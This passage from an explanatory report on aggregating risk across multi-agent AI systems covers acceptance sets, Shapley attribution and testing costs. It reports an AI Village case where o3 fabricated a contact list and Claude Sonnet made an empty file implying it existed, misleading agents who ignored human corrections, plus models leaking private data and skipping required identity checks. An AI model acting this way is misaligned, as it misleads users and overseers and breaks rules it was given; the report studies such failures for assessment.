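4. Keep the combinations that meet every limit. This set is the risk measure, and a riskier system has a smaller set.

Besides the lack of a common unit of harm, they give two reasons for preferring a set to a single number. Controls aren't interchangeable, since time spent on review doesn't make a payment reversible. Some harm is also permanent. A financial reserve can cover lost money, but it can't undo the theft of a dataset.

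In their simulation of customer-service agents, only review and reversal were available, and 53 percent of the combinations of the two were acceptable. Below a certain amount of review, no amount of reversal was enough, because reversal can't stop an irreversible catastrophe. A score for the system's current risk wouldn't show this. But which combinations are acceptable also depends on the statistic used for each harm. The 53 percent figure is for a version that limited the value at risk of financial losses to $2,500. With the same limit on expected shortfall, no combination was acceptable, and the system needed prevention as well. The parameters are illustrative, as in their other simulations.

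A weighted sum turns a hard limit into a finite penalty, which improvements elsewhere can outweigh. Nagaraj and Lee also argue that any single score does this, but some scores don't. For example, an assessor can divide each harm by its limit and report the largest ratio, which is at most 1 exactly when the system meets all the limits. The set's advantage over this ratio is that it shows which controls would fix a system that fails.

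The disadvantage is that sets often don't rank systems. Suppose system S needs at least 1 unit of review and 3 of reversal to be acceptable, and system T needs at least 2 of review and 1 of reversal. Neither set contains the other, so the measure doesn't show which system is riskier. If review costs 1 per unit and reversal costs 1.2, making S acceptable costs 4.6 and making T acceptable costs 3.2. If review costs 4 per unit and the price of reversal stays the same, the totals are 7.6 for S and 9.2 for T, so T becomes the more expensive system to make acceptable.

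Nagaraj and Lee choose the cheapest acceptable combination, which costs 8.88 units in their main example. This cost is again a single number, but calculating it requires prices only for the controls, which are easier to agree on than prices for harms. *A Unified Approach to Systemic Risk Measures via Acceptance Sets* (2015) includes a similar method for banks. It finds the smallest total amount of cash that secures the system when each institution receives its own share, and the shares can then be used to rank the institutions. Computing the whole set of acceptable combinations is harder and usually requires solving an optimisation problem with several objectives.

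### A risk figure for each agent

Another option is to report how one agent's failure changes the risk of each of the others. Suppose half of A's failures come from a cause that it shares with B and C. If A fails, B fails with probability 0.52 and C with probability 0.55, compared with 0.05 and 0.10 if the agents are independent. The figures depend on which agent fails first, so each agent needs its own list. If C fails first, the probabilities are only 0.11 for A and 0.14 for B, so a failure by A is a much stronger warning that the other agents will fail.

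*Incremental Risk Assessment for Cascading Failures in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Systems* (Liu, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) derives such a list, or vector, for agents that try to agree on a meeting time. Each agent keeps moving its estimate towards its neighbours' estimates, with random noise and communication delays. An agent fails if its estimate is too far from the group's average. Once some agents have failed, the method calculates the expected shortfall of every other agent's deviation and converts it into a risk index. The index is 0 if the expected shortfall is far below the failure threshold, and infinite if it reaches the threshold. When another agent fails, the method can update the vector without starting again.

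In a comparison of networks of 20 agents, the risk in a line of agents was concentrated near the failed agent and fell quickly with distance. When every agent communicated with every other, the remaining agents all had the same risk. In a star-shaped network, the central agent had the highest risk. More connections didn't always make the system safer, because with delayed communication they could increase the risk near the failed agents. An average over all the agents would hide most of these differences.

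The vector leaves out how likely the first failure is. In the fully connected network, the paper's settings imply that an agent's deviation has a standard deviation of about 0.003. The calculation assumes that one agent has deviated by 4, which the model's noise would practically never cause. Part of the effect on the other agents also arises only because deviations from an average add up to zero. If one agent is 4 above the average, the other 19 must be about 0.21 below it on average.

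Each entry describes one agent, so the vector doesn't show whether two of the remaining agents would fail together. The model also assumes linear responses and normally distributed noise, so pairwise correlations determine the whole joint distribution, which rules out cases like the three coin-toss systems. Language-model agents may not satisfy these assumptions.

### Dividing an event among agents and times

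After a disaster, people want to know which agents caused it and when. Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors:

1. Take a run that ended in an extreme event, and treat each agent's action at each time step as a separate contributor.
2. Replace every action with a safe one, such as holding shares instead of trading them.
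3. Restore the original actions one at a time, in random order, and record how much each one changes the system's risk.
4. Repeat this for 1,000 random orders and average the changes for each action.

The scores add up to the difference in risk between the original run and the safe one. The sum of an agent's scores is its share of the event, and the sum of the scores at one time step is that step's share.

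Tang and colleagues applied the method to a simulated economy, a stock market and a social network, using five older language models. In the economy, most of the risk built up early. The average gap between the actions' scores reaching 90 percent of the danger threshold and the event itself was 46 to 79 percent of the run's length, depending on the model. The gap was 3 to 22 percent in the market and under 2 percent in the social network.

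They also conclude that a small subset of agents typically drives extreme events. Their evidence is the Gini coefficient of the agents' contributions, which is 0 if all contributions are the same size and close to 1 if one agent in a large group accounts for everything. It averaged 0.46 to 0.61 in the economy, 0.43 to 0.51 in the market and 0.33 to 0.40 in the social network. But contributions drawn at random from a normal distribution around zero would give about 0.37 for the ten agents in the economy or the market, and about 0.39 for the twenty in the social network. The evidence for a few dominant agents is therefore reasonable for the economy, weaker for the market and absent for the social network.

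Replacing the ten actions with the highest Shapley scores with safe ones reduced the final risk by 51 to 78 percent in the market, 9 to 40 percent in the social network and 1 to 57 percent in the economy. In 14 of 15 settings, the reduction was larger than with any of four other methods. However, the test used the same safe actions that were used to calculate the scores, which favours the Shapley method.

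The scores describe an event that has already happened, so they don't show how likely another one is. They also depend on what counts as a safe action. In the economy, the safe action was to work and spend 80 percent of the available money, and a different safe action could have changed the scores. The method also replays the restored actions unchanged. If one agent's sale caused another to panic and sell, the second sale still takes place in simulations that leave out the first sale, so the first agent gets no blame for causing the panic.

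Shapley scores can be the same whether or not a harm came from interaction. In the compensation example, the two agents together exceed the cap by $20, so each agent's score is $10. Two agents that each cause a separate loss of $10 also get scores of $10. Stopping one agent eliminates the entire harm in the compensation case, but only half of it when the losses are separate.

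## How should someone choose a rule for a given system?

The choice depends on what the harm is, how the agents' failures lead to it, and what data the assessor can get. An assessor can work through this in seven steps:

1. Name the harm, its unit and the period. "Dollars lost per month" and "probability of a leak per year" both work, but "overall risk" doesn't.
2. Write the structure function, which states which combinations of failures cause the harm. Include any step that merges the agents' outputs, and what that step does when an agent is unavailable.
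3. Ask whether the harms add, so that two failures do twice the damage of one.
4. List the causes that agents share and the paths by which one agent's output reaches another.
5. Choose the rule, using the table below.
6. Where the dependence between agents is unknown, report a range instead of a single figure.
7. Run the whole system and compare the results with the prediction.

| What the assessor has found | Figure to report |
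|---|---|
| Harms add, and the long-run total is what matters | Sum of expected losses, or the mean when comparing systems of different sizes |
| Any one failure causes the full harm | Any-failure probability, or its range |
| Several agents must fail in the same run | Probability of those joint failures, from records of shared runs |
| Agents change one another's failure rates | Failure rate of the assembled system |
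| Every agent must meet the same limit | Maximum |

The period in step 1 matters because small risks add up with use. In the chemical-hazard test by Tunctürk and colleagues, the calculated risk of the majority vote was at most 6.2 percent per request. At 6.2 percent, the system would more likely than not fail at least once in 11 requests, if requests are independent.

Step 4 can change the answer more than any other step. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated panels in which two of three agents can carry a decision, then introduced a shared fault in what the agents observed, retrieved, derived or computed, or in a tool they used. The panels' failure rates rose from 0.2 to 1.3 percent of tasks without a fault to 82 to 99.6 percent with one. An assessor also needs to know how often the fault occurs. The retrieval fault raised the failure rate from 0.7 to 96.7 percent. If it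 is present in 1 percent of tasks, the overall rate is 0.99 × 0.007 + 0.01 × 0.967, or about 1.7 percent, and more than half of all failures come from the fault.

The range in step 6 should also cover uncertainty about how people will use the system. Tunctürk and colleagues first assumed that exactly 20 percent of requests were the easier kind. When they allowed that share to be anywhere from 5 to 35 percent, the range for the vote widened from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. They suggest repeating the assessment whenever the model, the prompt or the mix of requests changes, and releasing the new version only if it passes.

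### Two hundred agents that make $50 errors

Suppose a company runs 200 support agents. In each round of customer requests, each agent has a 1 percent chance of making one $50 error, such as a refund to the wrong person. The expected total loss is 200 × 0.01 × $50 = $100 per round, whether or not the agents tend to err together. The mean, $0.50 per agent, gives the same information if the number of agents is known.

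The any-failure probability, which is 87 percent if the agents are independent, is a poor choice here because it counts a round with one error the same as a round with 200.

Dependence between the agents' errors affects only how much the total loss varies. If the agents err independently, the standard deviation is about $70 per round. If one shared fault makes them all err at once, the company loses $10,000 in 1 percent of rounds and nothing in the rest, which still averages $100 per round. The sum is therefore enough if the company can absorb a $10,000 loss in one round.

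### Five agents that hold the same secret

Five agents can all read the same password, and each leaks it with probability 0.01 a month. The first leak does nearly all the damage, so the relevant figure is the probability of at least one leak. If the agents are independent, that probability is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9 percent. Without assuming independence, we can say only that it is between 1 and 5 percent. If half of each agent's leaks come from a cause that makes all five leak together, it is 3.0 percent.

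The maximum and the mean are both 1 percent, the bottom of the range. If the company tolerates a monthly risk of 2 percent, the system would pass under either rule, although its true risk may be more than twice the limit.

The range also depends on the 1 percent figure being right for agents in real use. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a study in which models leaked private information at a rate of roughly 40 percent when summarising meetings with several parties, despite explicit privacy instructions. It also cites evidence that models get worse at withholding information as conversations grow longer. If the 1 percent figure comes from short tests, the actual risk may be higher than 5 percent.

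Changing the system's design can be easier than narrowing the range. For example, the agents could use a placeholder for the password, while a separate program checks each request and inserts the real one. Only that program could then leak the password, so the assessor would need to estimate one probability instead of five probabilities and the dependence between them.

### A team that edits and reviews shared work

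Three agents write a report together, edit the same files and review one another's changes. Tested alone, each makes a serious error in 5 percent of reports. The maximum is 5 percent and the sum is 15 percent, but the team's risk can be lower than the maximum or higher than the sum. If one agent writes and the other two together catch 90 percent of its errors without adding any, the risk is 0.5 percent. If the agents treat everything in the shared files as fact, and an unfounded claim gets into the files in 20 percent of projects, the risk can exceed 20 percent.

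Something like this happened in mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital workspace. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested it held the list, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. Testing each agent alone could have revealed o3's habit of inventing things, but not how the other agents would respond to an empty file.

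The assessor therefore has to test the whole team, with the same files, tools and task lengths it will have when deployed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that organisations deploying agents do this even when every agent has passed its own evaluation. If a team completes 300 independent test projects without a serious error, its risk of a serious error on a similar project is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence.

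An assessor can test the reviewers with far fewer projects by planting errors. If 2 percent of drafts contain a serious error, testing the reviewers on 100 such errors takes about 5,000 ordinary projects, but only 100 projects if the assessor plants one error in each draft. If the reviewers miss 30 of the 100, the estimated risk from surviving errors is 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.6 percent. Any errors that the reviewers introduce add to the system's risk. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so the assessor still needs to include some ordinary projects.

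### An average with a cap

Some scoring tools combine an average with a worst-case rule. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, present AgentPex, which extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks a record of the agent's work against them. Seven evaluators each give a score from 0 to 100, where higher is better. AgentPex then calculates:

final score = the smaller of (lowest critical score) and (weighted mean of all scores)

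Critical evaluators have a weight of 3, and the others 2 or 1. The cap prevents good scores on minor points from hiding a serious failure. In one example, an agent cancelled the right flights but made several remarks that its instructions forbade. It scored 85 on the critical criterion covering those remarks, which capped its final score at 85.

AgentPex combines criteria for one agent, but an assessor could apply the same formula to several agents. For risks, where lower is better, the system risk would be either the highest risk among the critical agents or the weighted mean risk of all agents, whichever is larger. Suppose agents A, B and C have risks of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10 and weights of 3, 2 and 1, which gives a weighted mean of 0.043. If only A is critical, the system risk is 0.043, because the mean is higher than A's risk. If only C is critical, the system risk is 0.10.

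This rule assumes the assessor knows in advance which agents can cause harm that the others can't offset. It is still an averaging function, so the score doesn't reflect how many agents there are or whether they fail together.

The evidence supports AgentPex's checks more than its formula. Sharma and colleagues applied AgentPex to 424 records of customer-service work by three older models. Of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet records with a perfect outcome score, 48 contained at least one procedural breach. But in this evaluation they didn't compare the capped average with a plain one. o4-mini had the highest average final score, 62.9, but was the only model that skipped required identity checks, which it did seven times. Rules about the order of steps, such as checking identity before changing an account, aren't in the critical group, so breaking one doesn't necessarily cap the score.

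Sharma and colleagues also warn that two evaluators can penalise the same mistake. For example, AgentPex may file a rule against replying to the user while calling a tool under both the order of steps and the style of output. Output is a critical criterion, so how the rule is filed can alone determine the cap. A similar problem arises when agents share a fault, because one bad database can raise the scores of five agents and look like five separate risks.

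### Adding penalties along a graph

Narayanan and Nagaraj take account of which agents use one another's outputs. They draw their simulated inventory of 17 bank agents as a graph with 15 arrows, each running from an agent to one that uses its output. An agent is upstream of another if a path of arrows leads from it to the other. When an agent fails its validation test, the framework blocks every agent downstream and raises their scores:

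combined score = own score + 15 × (failed agents upstream) + 5 × (blocked agents upstream)

In the simulation, the trade-execution agent fails. This blocks six agents and leaves ten running. Some of the scores are:

| Agent | Status | Own score | Failed upstream | Blocked upstream | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade execution | Failed | 35.2 | 0 | 0 | 35.2 |
| Position limit monitor | Blocked | 20.0 | 1 | 0 | 35.0 |
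| Limit-breach alerting | Blocked | 16.4 | 1 | 1 | 36.4 |
| Reporting formatter | Blocked | 4.8 | 1 | 2 | 29.8 |
| Capital reporter | Running | 29.0 | 0 | 0 | 29.0 |

Narayanan and Nagaraj use the combined score only to show how deeply a failure affects an agent. The score isn't a probability or an expected loss. They chose the penalties of 15 and 5 rather than estimating them, and these penalties give the alerting agent a higher score than the agent that failed, and the formatter a higher score than the capital reporter.

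The decision to block doesn't use the penalties. It assumes that a failure contaminates everything downstream, with no chance that a later agent corrects it. This is reasonable for an emergency stop, where an unnecessary stop only loses some work. The same assumption would overestimate risk in any system whose agents check their inputs.

The graph can also miss common causes. No arrows connect the three other top-tier agents to the failed one, so in the graph they keep running, even if all four use the same base model and that model caused the failure. An assessor could fix this by adding the base model to the graph, upstream of every agent that runs on it.

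The simulation shows that the algorithm works as designed, but it doesn't show that real failures spread this way. Narayanan and Nagaraj chose the graph and forced the failure. Their separate monitor for changes in agents' reasoning flagged the failed agent and the six blocked agents, but they had inserted changes into exactly those seven agents.

### When the agents belong to several organisations

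An assessor may not be able to get the data that a better rule needs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, divides deployments into three tiers according to the least governance that any two interacting agents share:

- Under *singular governance*, one organisation controls every agent.
- Under *federated governance*, several organisations run agents under agreed rules.
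- In *open environments*, agents meet unknown agents with no common authority.

Suppose A and B belong to one company, whose logs show that they fail together in 1 percent of runs. The probability that A or B fails is then 0.02 + 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.06. What the company can work out about the any-failure probability depends on who owns C:

| Tier | What the company knows about C | Any-failure probability |
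|---|---|---|
| Singular | C's result in every run | One estimate, such as 0.145 |
| Federated, without shared logs | C's failure rate of 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.16 |
| Open | Nothing | 0.06 to 1 |

These figures also assume that each agent fails as often when working with the others as its individual score indicates. If C's messages can mislead A and B, the company needs to test the agents together even to get a valid range.

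Under federated governance, the agreement can require shared logs and joint tests, which would give the company nearly the same data as if it owned C. Without those logs and tests, the company can test against imitations it builds of the other organisations' agents, but the results depend on how well it guesses their design.

In an open environment, a test can't show that an unknown agent lacks an ability, because the agent may be hiding it. The report therefore advises treating every outside agent as potentially hostile and setting hard limits on what one's own agents can do. Such limits give a maximum that doesn't depend on any probability. For example, if a payment system stops each of a company's 20 purchasing agents at $500 a day, together they can't spend more than $10,000 a day, whoever they deal with.

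A system can change tier without its owner noticing. For instance, a customer-service system built for people leaves the singular tier when a customer sends an agent to use it. According to the Australian government's summary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, the available controls depend on how much governance the agents share, not on their design or task.

### When a better estimate is worth its cost

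More information about dependence is valuable only if it could change the decision. Suppose the five agents that share a password save their company $35,000 a month, and a leak would cost $1 million. The expected loss is $10,000 a month if the monthly probability of a leak is 1 percent, and $50,000 if it is 5 percent. If the company considers these two cases equally likely, the expected loss is $30,000 a month, so approving the system brings an expected gain of $5,000 a month.

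If a test revealed the true probability, the company would approve the system only in the better case, where it would gain $25,000 a month. The average gain over the two cases would be $12,500 a month, so the test is worth up to $7,500 a month, or $90,000 in the first year. But if a leak cost only $100,000, the expected loss would be at most $5,000 a month. The company would then approve the system in both cases, so the test would be worth nothing for this decision.

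A test of the whole system can cost much less than $90,000. In 300 simulated months, the company should expect about 3 months with a leak if the monthly probability of a leak is 1 percent, and about 15 if it is 5 percent. If the company rejects the system when 8 or more months have a leak, it will make the wrong decision less than 2 percent of the time in either case. At $100 per simulated month, the test costs $30,000. Checking the records automatically adds little to the cost, since AgentPex cost about $0.019 per record, or $190 for 10,000.

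Modelling the interactions, as Ganguly and colleagues do, may not be worth the effort if the aim is only to estimate the system's failure rate, because the marked runs needed to train the model already give that rate. The model is more useful for choosing which later outputs to check or run again.

Testing takes more work for large systems and rare harms. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that the number of possible states grows combinatorially with the number of agents, and that runs from the same starting point can end differently. Developers therefore test simplified versions, which may not behave like the real system. To show with 95 percent confidence that a catastrophe happens in fewer than one in a million runs, they would need about 3 million runs without one.

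A company with many systems can't test them all in depth, so it needs a crude rule to decide which to examine first. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) proposes rating each system from 1 to 3 on autonomy, reversibility, how far damage could spread, and how often its behaviour rules change. Certain controls are mandatory if the weighted average is at least 2.5. With equal weights, a system that gets the worst rating for reversibility and spread and the best for the other two scores only 2.0, so those controls aren't mandatory for it. Requiring them whenever any rating is 3 would avoid this but lead to more reviews.

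When any failure is fatal and the agents don't influence one another, the per-agent risks provide a more rigorous screen. The system is acceptable if their sum is within the limit, however the failures are related, and unacceptable if the largest is above the limit. Information about dependence is necessary only for systems in between. The five agents with the password would pass at a limit of 6 percent and fail at 0.5 percent, but judging them at 2 percent would require that information.

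Other crude rules can clear a dangerous system by mistake, so their value depends on how often this happens and how much it costs. Suppose a company has 200 systems and a full test costs $30,000 per system. A rule that clears 150 of them saves $4.5 million in testing. If each dangerous system cleared by mistake costs the company $1 million, the rule is worth using with four such mistakes but not with five.
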